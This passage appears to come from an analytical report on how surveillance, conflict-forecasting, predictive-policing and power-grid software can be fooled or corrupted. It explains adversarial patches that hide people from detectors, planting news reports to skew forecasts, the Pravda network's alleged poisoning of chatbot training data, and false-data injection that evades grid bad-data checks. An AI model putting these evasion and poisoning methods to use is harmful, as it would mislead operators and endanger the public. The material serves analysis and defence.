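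Entrevue's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement la loi Ripost* reports that the National Assembly passed the law by 351 votes to 179. The Constitutional Council upheld most of it in August, according to La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien*.

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the new law also lets authorities use the software around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, as well as at events. A permit can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues. The group, which opposes the technology, expects this to become almost permanent surveillance. A government amendment in the Assemblée nationale required officials to suspend a permit once its conditions no longer applied, but a threat of terrorism at a big railway station rarely has a clear end. According to Başhoruz's *France :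 le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), the transport minister has named the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites.

A Senate review found the results from the Games too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, although all four operators praised it. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, notes that neither parliamentarians nor the evaluation committee thought the software had contributed significantly to security there. In the Senate debate, described in Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, the socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie said the software didn't work on crowd movements. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, called it an indispensable aid for operators facing a wall of screens.

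The wider law fits some of the technical findings better than the first law did. The software performed better in station corridors than in open spaces, and operators got better results when they had weeks to adjust it. These findings support using it to watch a platform edge for months, but the trial produced only a handful of crowd-movement alerts, too few to justify relying on it to recognise a panic.

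### False alarms and false counts

During the Cannes festival the system raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer to go and look. The 11,555 they did not deal with might have included something serious. The Comité d’évaluation warned that too many false alarms make operators lose confidence in a system. The attack with stray cats and blowing trees in Comiter's report relies on the same effect. In the French trial a single step in the wrong direction could set off an alert, so a few people with no technical skill could keep operators busy by walking the wrong way.

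Officers can also believe an alarm too quickly. The French systems showed the operator the type of event detected but didn't mark it in the picture. An operator who reads "firearm" then has to search a busy scene for one, and may mistake another object for a gun because he expects to see one. At the Cannes Christmas market, police went to check a weapon alert and found an unsharpened katana that someone had won at a fairground stall. The later version also detected children's toy guns. The police in Cannes had time to check, but during a riot an alert for a toy gun could send frightened, armed officers towards a child.

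Counting errors carry a different risk. If the software counts too few people at a station entrance, staff may keep letting more in, and if it counts too many, they may close the entrance and push the crowd back into a narrow street, causing the dangerous crowding they wanted to prevent. SNCF's study of the Gare de Lyon shows why staff should be cautious about a low density figure, since the crowding may be outside the camera's view.

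The number of people at a protest also affects how politicians and the press treat it. On 16 May 2026 London police estimated that 50,000 people had joined a nationalist march, while a supporter claimed online that there were "millions". Both organisers and their opponents would gain from shifting an official count. The easiest way might be to choose which cameras to include or to persuade whoever sets the threshold, neither of which requires attacking the model.

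### Patches that hide people from detectors

In 2019 Thys and colleagues became the first to make printable patches that fool person detectors, according to *PBCAT* (2025). The attacker searches for a pattern *P* that lowers the highest "person" score *s* that the detector gives its wearer, averaged over many distances, angles and lighting conditions:

*P*\* = arg min average[max *s*(*x*, *P*)]

If the score falls below the threshold, the detector draws no box and leaves the person out of its output. Later researchers repeated the pattern across whole garments so that it worked from more angles, or made it look like ordinary camouflage.

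Recent tests with real objects show strong effects under favourable conditions. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), the researchers fixed an A4 sheet to a pedestrian's chest and filmed him from an approaching car. The detector failed completely when the sheet carried the attack pattern. It found him with more than 90 percent confidence when the sheet was blank, so the paper alone wasn't hiding him. The researchers admitted that they couldn't strictly control all the conditions.

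Adversarial patches are less effective at a distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a printed patch in 540 frames from a phone camera. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses people or draws false boxes, was 60 percent at the closest range and 85 percent at nine metres. The detector also did better in brighter light. Two defences almost eliminated the patch's effect, but a third sometimes mistook people for patches, which made the detector worse at finding them.

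Larger patterns may defeat such defences. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit covered in a repeating pattern defeated several of them in physical tests. The newest experiment, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), made 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked most consistently when its wearer faced the camera and less well at 30 degrees to either side. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86 percent.

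A protester faces worse conditions than these. Authorities often mount cameras high up to protect them from damage, so the cameras look down on people from well beyond nine metres. The protester also doesn't know which detector the police use. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes complete knowledge of one detector when designing a patch, then tests whether the patch also works on others. To make the tests repeatable, it displays the patch on a flat screen, which does not crease like a shirt.

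Hiding one person would barely change a crowd count. To remove a tenth of a crowd of 50,000, organisers would need 5,000 people wearing adversarial patches that worked every time. Adding false people to the count might be easier. A crowd counter that uses a density map sums the values of every pixel instead of drawing a box around each person, so a pattern on an empty wall could inflate the count if the model misread it as a mass of heads. Researchers have made patches against crowd counters, but they have tested these with real cameras much less than they have tested patches against person detectors.

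Fashion companies now sell "adversarial" clothing. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, said in *‘Adversarial clothing’* (Hill, 2026) that one celebrity could make it mainstream. Experts cautioned that whether it works depends on the surveillance system and the conditions. Buyers cannot test a jacket against the police's software, and an unusual pattern could make them easier for an officer to follow.

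### What crowds do instead

Protesters mostly avoid recognition with methods that work against human observers as well as software. TRT World's *With painted faces, artists fight facial recognition tech* reported that Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists routinely wore masks. They also carried umbrellas, which block a camera's view from above. Smoke hides everyone in it from any make of detector.

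The same report describes the Dazzle Club, a group of London artists who painted geometric shapes on their faces and led silent walks through the city, one of which nineteen people attended. The artists checked their designs with the face detection on their phones, which shows only that the paint worked against that software. But their main aim was to start a discussion about surveillance, which required conspicuous paint. In Moscow, police reportedly arrested activists for a similar protest.

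Weather and crowding can make the software fail even when no one is attacking it. Technicians in Paris adjusted it in fine weather before the Games, and heavy rain at the start forced operators to switch some cameras off. People standing close together hid others from view. When something knocked a camera out of position, as a protester could do with a pole, its marked detection area no longer matched the ground and operators had to set it up again.

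A crowd that changes its route leaves the marked areas. Police can send a drone after it, but the drone's camera captures mostly the tops of heads, and setting a density threshold requires some knowledge of what is normal in that place. Police can therefore learn only a limited amount from software designed for planned events when a march becomes unpredictable.

### The protester as attacker

Security research calls all these people attackers. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) objected to this in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They pointed to a US military research programme that sought machine learning "incapable of being deceived" without specifying by whom. A person who interferes with a surveillance system could equally be a bank robber, a democracy activist or an academic investigating its errors. Defences against disguise are "dual use", as Comiter said of the patterned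 glasses, because they work against protesters as well as robbers.

Their argument also applies to attacks other than disguises. A photographer might alter pictures of a protest before publishing them so that face recognition fails on the people shown. Membership inference could help people find out whether they have a legal case against a company that used their photographs. Engineers who harden a model against these attacks also remove ways to resist it or hold its owner to account.

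Albert and her co-authors describe an arms race between protesters and the state. Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered ones. Protesters turn to specially patterned clothes and spectacles, and the state hardens its models against these too. Eventually the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or how they walk. People can't easily change how they walk, so everyone ends up under closer surveillance than at the start, including those who never hid their faces.

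The researchers concede that this may seem far-fetched. The middle of the story is the weakest, since patterned spectacles are little used in real protests. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the state could go straight from masks to gait recognition. The story also leaves out the simpler response of ordering people to take their masks off. A government that can do this has less need to harden its software.

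The harm from hardening a system against attack depends on what the system does. A crowd counter that resists false patterns can prevent a crush at a stadium without revealing who is there. A person detector that still works when people carry umbrellas or wear masks helps police follow a march, but doesn't identify the marchers. The case against hardening is strongest for face recognition, where a better defence directly removes a protester's anonymity.

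Albert and colleagues recommend that suppliers refuse to harden systems for governments that would use them against protesters. They also suggest building in logs of how people use and attack the systems, to expose misuse. These logs could backfire, because if wearing a mask counts as an attack, they would also record masked protesters. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary rules did little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware.

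### Masks and facial recognition in London

Police reply that crowds also shelter violent people. Someone attacked by a masked man at a march has rights too. Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, argues in AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if it can't keep up with criminals' use of technology.

The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest on 16 May 2026, when more than 4,000 officers kept a nationalist march away from a pro-Palestinian one. Reuters reported that the force had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety from someone attending. It put the cameras on the approaches to the nationalist march, not on the route.

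Police made 43 arrests that day. Three came from facial recognition, all of people wanted for missing a court date, and the Met linked none of them to either protest (Bicer, 2026, *Police arrest 43 in central London to prevent clashes during rival protests*). The arrests therefore don't support the reason the police gave for using the cameras. The person they feared may have stayed away because of the cameras or may never have planned to come, and the published figures don't show which.

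Campaigners' objection is also hard to test. Big Brother Watch (2026) said before the march that facial recognition would put many people off expressing their views. Tens of thousands came, but a head count doesn't show who stayed away. People with insecure jobs or immigration cases may be the most likely to do so, and they are unlikely to tell a pollster.

UKNIP's *43 Arrested During Central London Protest Policing Operation, Met Police Confirm* also lists three arrests at the pro-Palestinian march for failing to remove face coverings when required, the same number as police made through facial recognition. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has called on police chiefs to use facial recognition at protests. Big Brother Watch criticised its use in combination with mask bans and licence-plate readers, and listed lawful reasons for covering one's face, such as fear of losing a job or being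 attacked in the press.

The police have the better argument for scanning faces at a protest when they are looking for a particular dangerous person, can say why they expect that person to attend, and keep the watchlist short. Their argument is much weaker for a general list of wanted people, whom officers could look for on any shopping street without making protesters submit to a face scan. A ban on masks weakens it further, because lawful protesters lose their protection while someone who intends violence may ignore the ban, and officers would have to get through the crowd to arrest them for it.

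### The five exposure questions

| Question | Crowd counting | Behaviour and weapon alerts | Remote less-lethal weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put inputs before the system? | Everyone in view | Everyone in view | Everyone in view |
| What does an attacker gain? | A larger or smaller official crowd | Distracted officers, or operators who ignore alarms | Escape, or an injury that discredits the police or army |
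| How many units fail together? | All cameras with the same model or threshold | All cameras with the same software, or in the same rain | All turrets with the same tracking software |
| How fast does an error become action? | Minutes | Minutes, or less for a weapon alert | Seconds |
| Would anyone notice? | An absurd total, yes; one overcrowded corner, perhaps too late | A false alarm, yes; a missed event, rarely | A wrong hit, yes |

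Operators could check fairly easily whether the software misses events. The French committee wanted staff to leave a bag on a platform or walk into a forbidden area and see whether the software reacted. When the Paris police, at the committee's request, finally checked one day's patrols at Vaires-sur-Marne, they found that it had detected both patrols that entered the area. Most operators never ran such tests. Until they do, they won't know how much the software misses on an ordinary day, and they will have no baseline for a day when somebody is trying to fool it.

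## Crisis prediction and predictive policing

A government that expects a civil war or a wave of burglaries can send mediators or police officers before it begins. Forecasting software uses past events, news reports, economic statistics and sometimes weather or satellite data to estimate where trouble is likely. Crowd software interprets camera footage from the day, whereas forecasts depend mostly on records written by people, some of whom have a stake in the result.

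### From a news report to a deployment

Event coding turns written reports of an attack into a database entry that records who attacked whom, where, when and how many died. If gunmen kill six people in a remote district, for example, the reports might include a local reporter's story, a news agency's repeat of it and residents' online posts. Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, whose records many forecasters use, do much of this coding by reading the reports themselves. Other projects use software. Both methods can count one attack twice if two newspapers name different villages, or miss an attack if no reporter got there.

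How a single death is coded can change a country's record from peaceful to violent, because the UCDP counts fighting between organised groups as an armed conflict once it kills at least 25 people in a year. This gives governments a reason to hide deaths and rebel groups a reason to invent them.

Engineers then turn the events into features, the numbers that a model takes as input, such as deaths last month or years since the last conflict. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths for whole countries and for the squares of a grid. Each square is about 55 kilometres wide near the equator (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). A square that straddles a border belongs to whichever country has more of it, so deaths in one country may count towards the other's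 total.

The European Union's early-warning system shows how a forecast can lead to a deployment. Its statistical part is the Global Conflict Risk Index, which Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues revised for the European Commission in *The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022* (2022). The index uses 22 variables, including corruption, child mortality and recent fighting, to estimate the risk of violent conflict inside 138 countries over the next four years. It calculates the probability using logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

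Officials then combine the ranking with intelligence assessments and diplomats' knowledge. Bressan (2024) reports in *The power and limits of data for peace* that senior managers receive a list of 20 countries each year and choose ten priorities, taking the EU's political interests and influence into account. Staff plan what to do in each country, such as mediation or job programmes, and carry it out over two years. A report would have to get through many meetings before it affected spending, which hinders false reports but also true ones. Bressan considers the follow-up to warnings the system's weak spot.

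*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey for a Brussels workshop in March 2025. Most of the policymakers who responded regularly used quantitative data, but few had adopted AI tools. They cited poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data.

### How good the forecasts are

Forecasters can achieve high accuracy without predicting any conflict, because most places are peaceful most of the time. Hegre and his co-authors report that 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of grid-square months have no recorded deaths. A program that always forecast peace would be right 99 percent of the time on the grid but would miss every month with deaths.

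False alarms also far outnumber correct warnings when events are rare, as they do with face watchlists. If violence occurred in 100 of 10,000 grid-square months, and a model correctly flagged 80 of those but also flagged 5 percent of the peaceful ones, only about one warning in seven would be right.

VIEWS does fairly well at identifying the worst wars. PRIO (2025) reported that the system correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. To judge these results, a buyer would need to know how many of the ten could be named by copying the previous year's list. For 2026, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time of the forecast. PRIO noted that the system's forecasts tend to be conservative.

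On a finer scale, VIEWS can predict violence over too wide an area around places with past violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) looked at the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Its forecast map resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths.

Complex models have had trouble beating simple ones. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse than a rule that always forecast no change. In the next competition, a benchmark supplied by the organisers led both rankings in February 2025, according to PRIO. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) found that models using only recent violence matched or beat more complex ones across several countries. The paper argues that this result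 reflects the nature of conflict, because violence leads to more violence and slow-changing conditions such as poverty add little.

The EU index also relies mainly on past conflict. In tests on the years 2017 to 2020, it scored 0.924 on a measure of how well it finds conflicts without raising many false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.878 for the previous version. Part of the gain came from projecting variables such as GDP forward instead of assuming they would stay the same. The researchers apparently used the same test years to choose the projection method for each variable, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. The index leaves out wars between states, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

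All these systems are therefore best at predicting that a war will continue, which officials usually know already, and worst at predicting an outbreak in a peaceful country, where a warning would be most useful. Hegre and colleagues want forecasters to publish a range of outcomes with probabilities, because a single average doesn't show whether there is a small chance of many deaths. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 percent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first should worry a peacekeeping force.

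The EU's developers decided to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer conflicts, which can make economic sense. A study with the International Monetary Fund, cited at the Brussels workshop, found that a dollar spent on prevention could save up to $103. At that ratio, prevention that always worked would pay for itself even if the risk of war was only 1 percent. However, $103 is an upper limit, and prevention often fails.

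Raven Sentry, a US military project in Afghanistan that ended when American forces left in 2021, tried to predict individual insurgent attacks. Its software combined records of past attacks with open-source information such as the weather. Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel, reported in *Raven Sentry* (2024) that it reached about 70 percent accuracy by October 2020. That figure means little without the rate of attacks and the number of false warnings. The design gave some protection against deception, because attacks were more likely on dark nights and insurgents can't falsify the phase of the moon as they can published information.

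### Attackers who only have to publish

Anyone trying to poison a face recognition model needs access to its training photographs. To influence a forecast that reads the news, an attacker may only have to publish some. Consider a made-up model that estimates the risk of violence in a district from *x*, the number of recent reports of unrest:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 ln(1 + *x*)

The log-odds is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of violence. With ten genuine reports, the log-odds is about −2.08 and the risk is about 11 percent. If an attacker plants 90 false reports, the total rises to 100 and the risk to about 42 percent. The attacker has changed only the input data, and the model has processed it correctly.

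A rebel group could plant reports to draw troops to the wrong district, and a speculator could do the same to frighten investors. At first, these reports only change the model's input. They become poisoning in the strict sense when engineers add them to the historical records and train the next version of the model on them.

The operator's two obvious defences are to remove duplicates, so that 90 copies of a story count once, and to give less weight to reports from unknown sources.

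| Situation | Effective number of reports | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 genuine reports | 10 | 11 percent |
| 90 planted reports added, no defence | 100 | 42 percent |
| The 90 are copies of three stories, and duplicates count once | 13 | 13 percent |
| The 90 are all different, and each counts as a tenth of a report | 19 | 17 percent |
| 900 different planted reports, each counting as a tenth | 100 | 42 percent |
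| A real crisis with 10 trusted reports and 90 from unknown residents, each counting as a tenth | 19 | 17 percent |

Removing duplicates works well against simple copying, but a language model can easily write 90 versions of the same lie. Weighting means the attack must be ten times as large, which may not make it ten times as expensive. Weighting can also suppress real warnings when there is no attack. In the last row, residents noticed a real crisis before the established press did, and weighting reduces it to 17 percent, the same as the fake one. This mistake is most likely in districts far from any newspaper office.

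Neither defence helps if reports are missing, because an operator can only verify reports that are published. If a government expels journalists and the number of genuine reports falls from ten to two, the estimated risk falls to about 4 percent.

The formula also makes predictions for quiet districts easy to manipulate. Ten planted reports raise the predicted risk from about 2 to 11 percent in a district with no news, but add only about two percentage points in a district that already has 100 reports.

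The EU index is much harder to influence this way because it updates once a year and uses mostly slow-changing variables, but this also prevents it from reacting to sudden events. Bressan therefore recommends adding automated text analysis, and speakers at the Brussels workshop described software that searches the news for signs of coups and other crises. This would probably help predict outbreaks that current models miss, but it would also give anyone who publishes news a way to influence the warnings.

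### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to publish for machines is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repeat Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network has about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Riddle, the American Sunlight Project estimated about three million articles a year, found that the sites had almost no real readers, and concluded that their main audience was AI systems. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's researchers called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots. But they described the aim only as a "potential intent", and a lack of readers doesn't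 prove whom the articles were for.

Whether it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) publicised the result. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later asked whether the alarm had become a moral panic.

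*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, repeating each question from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of these used the site to support the claim. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had labelled a claim as disinformation.

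The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only in response to narrow questions about details the mainstream press hadn't covered. This explains the pattern well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. The researchers also mention that people may create voids deliberately. Their sample is smaller than it looks, since the 416 answers are repeated replies to only 13 questions. The gap between 33 and 5 percent may largely reflect which questions each team chose.

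Neither study tested a conflict forecast, and nobody has publicly shown that the network changed one. The data-void explanation should still worry forecasters, because an early-warning system looks every day at obscure villages that chatbot users rarely ask about, and a few false articles may be most of what is available on them. However, the network's millions of articles would have little effect on a forecaster who removed duplicates, since almost none of the content is original. A smaller campaign with original stories about one district could be more effective and would attract less attention.

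### Warnings that change the outcome

Forecasts can also be wrong because people act on them. A warning of war, for example, may prompt mediation that prevents the war. Researchers call such a forecast performative, meaning that it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible.

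Let *p* be the published risk and *R*(*p*) the actual risk once everyone has reacted. The forecast is right if *p* = *R*(*p*). Suppose a district has a 60 percent risk of violence without a warning, and that the government sends more help the higher the forecast is:

*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*

A published forecast of 60 percent reduces the risk to 30 percent, so the forecast is twice the actual risk. A published forecast of 40 percent results in a risk of 40 percent, so it is correct. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecast that stays correct after publication exists whenever *R* is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the risk.

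Governments often react in jumps. If ministers send peacekeepers only when the forecast reaches 50 percent, and the peacekeepers reduce the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent, no single forecast can be correct. A forecast of 50 percent or more leads to a risk of 20 percent, and a lower forecast leaves the risk at 60 percent. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction, in a more modern sense, is always possible however people react, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is a poor goal because, as in the first example, the "wrong" forecast of 60 percent can leave the district safer than the correct forecast of 40 percent.

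Machine learning adds a further complication, because engineers retrain the model on data that its earlier forecasts have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear after an agency deploys a model with parameters *θ*. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

*θ*ₛ = arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ))

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have had a lower error after its own deployment:

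*θ*ₒ = arg min Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the model affects the data weakly enough. The stable model may not be the optimal one, and the agency can't check whether it is from its own data, which only show what happened under the model it used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

A successful warning can also spoil the training data. If mediators prevent a war, the database records peace, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on these records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. An agency can reduce the problem by recording what it did in response to each warning, but it still has to guess what would have happened without that response.

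Adversaries can also read crisis forecasts. VIEWS publishes its forecasts, and a public EU portal includes short-term ones, according to the Union Civil Protection Knowledge Network. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux's argument that adversaries who learn of a forecast may change their plans and so make it wrong. An insurgent who knows that soldiers expect attacks on dark nights can attack on a bright one, though with less cover.

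*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as a form of the same problem, since the attacker changes an input in response to the model. For a defender, though, a planted false report is very different from a moved ambush. Better checking may catch the false report, but if insurgents attack somewhere else, the forecast can fail even when every record is accurate. Keeping forecasts secret makes this adaptation harder, but it also keeps them from aid agencies.

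### Police records that confirm themselves

In predictive policing, an agency can corrupt its own data without any attacker. The software uses past crime records to direct patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, the new records go into the model, and the model directs officers back to the same places.

PredPol, for years the best-known product, treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected crime rate in area *r* at time *t*:

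*λ*ᵣ(*t*) = *μ*ᵣ + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ*ᵣ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time *tᵢ*, adds an amount that fades at speed *ω*, and *θ* sets how strongly one incident leads to more. The formula uses only recorded incidents, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. They compared its predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. As the simulated police fed the crimes they discovered back into PredPol, its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that these neighbourhoods were predominantly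 Black. The study did not measure what real patrols did.

Ensign and colleagues then explained the loop mathematically. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide which area to visit, then puts it back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The final share of patrols depends on chance and on which balls were in the urn at the start. If the old records contain 30 incidents from one area and 10 from the other, the first area will, on average, receive 75 percent of patrols in the long run. Past bias in the records therefore becomes permanent, even if every officer behaves perfectly from now on.

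If the crime rates are 10 and 11 percent, the officer eventually spends all his time in the second area. But by a rough calculation from the urn model, starting from equal records, recorded incidents in that area would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before it received nine patrols in ten, so bias in the starting records is the more practical concern when rates are similar. Software that always sends officers to the area with the highest forecast, as PredPol does, could go wrong much sooner.

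Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The figures below come from applying the researchers' formula to the same two areas.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 11 percent area |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| One tenth | 62 percent |
| Half | 54 percent |
| All | 52 percent, its fair share |

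Using residents' reports to predict crime assumes that people report crimes in proportion to how often they occur. People who distrust the police may not call, and a hostile neighbour or a gang can make false reports. Relying on residents therefore reduces the police's influence on the data but gives other interested people more.

Ensign and colleagues also showed that police can break the feedback loop by correcting the data before the model uses them. For example, if one of two areas gets 80 percent of patrols, the police can keep a random 20 percent of the incidents that officers discover there and a random 80 percent of those discovered in the other area. Discarding more records from the heavily patrolled area offsets the extra patrols. Police can also send a few patrols to randomly chosen areas. Officers then spend some time on quiet streets, but they collect data that the forecast did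 not influence.

Later evidence raises doubts about whether the forecasts are useful at all. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) checked 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than half a percent matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The sample included only predictions for places that police hadn't patrolled, so deterrence doesn't explain the result. However, each prediction covered a small area for part of a day, so even good predictions would usually not match a crime. Comparing the software with random choices or a map of last year's crimes would have made the study more informative.

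Policy has concentrated on forecasts about individuals. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Act doesn't ban forecasts about places, where these feedback loops arise.

### Interested sources and the five exposure questions

Most of the people who can change a forecast never need to touch the forecasting server. An agency whose threat model is built around an outside hacker would protect the server and control who can log in, which is sensible but wouldn't stop these people. A ministry can make the economic figures it sends abroad look better than they are, and a police commander judged on burglary numbers can record a burglary as lost property. An analyst can also sway the final decision. Bressan warns that the decision shouldn't depend on how persuasive an individual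 is, and recommends that experts give their judgements as percentages so that others can check them later.

| Question | Structural risk index | Forecast that reads the news | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put inputs before the system? | Governments, statisticians and event coders | Anyone who publishes | Police officers and anyone who reports a crime |
| What does an attacker gain? | More aid or less scrutiny | Troops or aid in the wrong place, or frightened investors | Patrols kept away from one street or sent to another |
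| How many units fail together? | All forecasts that use the same event data | All forecasts that read the same sources | All districts that use the same records and software |
| How fast does an error become action? | Months to years | Days to months | The next shift |
| Would anyone notice? | Rarely, because nobody can observe a risk directly | Perhaps, if someone traces the reports | Rarely, because new arrests seem to confirm the forecast |

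VIEWS and the EU index both use the UCDP's conflict records, so a false or missing event could bias both forecasts in the same direction. If an official checks one against the other, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who visited a district separately.

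## Power grids: forecasting, state estimation and automated control

Grid operators, like the officials who use conflict forecasts, rely on predictions and on reports from places they can't see. But grid operators have much less time to correct a mistake, because electricity supply has to match demand second by second. When supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. If it drops too far, automatic equipment disconnects customers and power stations to prevent damage, and a blackout can spread.

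The software behind these decisions is an obvious target for a hostile state. In the best-known attacks on real grids, however, intruders attacked the equipment directly, and none is known to have deceived a model.

### Where grids use machine learning

Operators forecast the next day's demand and the output of wind and solar farms, then decide which power stations should run. During the day they use measurements to estimate the power flowing on each line. They look for failing equipment and simulate what would happen if a line or generator went out of service. They then adjust generators, switches and voltages, partly by hand and partly with automatic controllers.

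Machine learning is well established in grid forecasting but much less so in control. The table draws on two sources. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks on these models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

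| Task | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand and renewable output from past figures and weather | Routine |
| Equipment monitoring | Warns engineers of early signs of failure | In use, mostly as advice |
| State estimation | Works out the condition of the grid from its meters | Routine with a fixed formula; experimental with neural networks |
| Security assessment | Predicts whether the grid would survive a fault | Tried on the European and New Orleans grids |
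| Fault location | Finds a fault from its effect on nearby measurements | Mostly research |
| Control by reinforcement learning | Chooses actions that it learned by trial and error | Experimental |

Grid operators want machine learning for tasks such as security assessment, where simulating every possible fault takes a lot of computing time. The European iTesla project therefore used decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about the grid's condition. The French operator RTE hopes machine learning will eventually help it run its network autonomously.

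### How false measurements can agree with one another

State estimation rarely involves a trained model, but the best-known result on deceiving grid software comes from it. A control center can't measure everything it needs to know, and some of its meters are always slightly wrong. It therefore collects more measurements than it needs and finds the state of the grid that best fits them.

Let *z* be the list of *m* measurements and *x* the *n* unknown quantities that describe the grid. In the simplified version that engineers often use, the two are related by

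*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *H* is a table of numbers that depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and *e* is the meters' error. The computer calculates a best estimate, *x̂*, and then the readings that the meters should have given if it were correct, *Hx̂*. The size of the difference is the residual:

*r* = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

If the residual exceeds a threshold, the operator concludes that at least one measurement is bad. Engineers designed this test for broken meters, which usually disagree with the meters around them.

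Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can get past the test by making the false readings agree. He chooses the error *c* that he wants in the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the measurements. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residual is

‖(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

which is what it was before. The false readings describe a grid that could exist, so there is nothing for the test to find, however large *c* is.

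Suppose three equally accurate meters read the same quantity, whose true value is 10. The best estimate is simply their average.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 12 | 10.67 | 1.63 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 |
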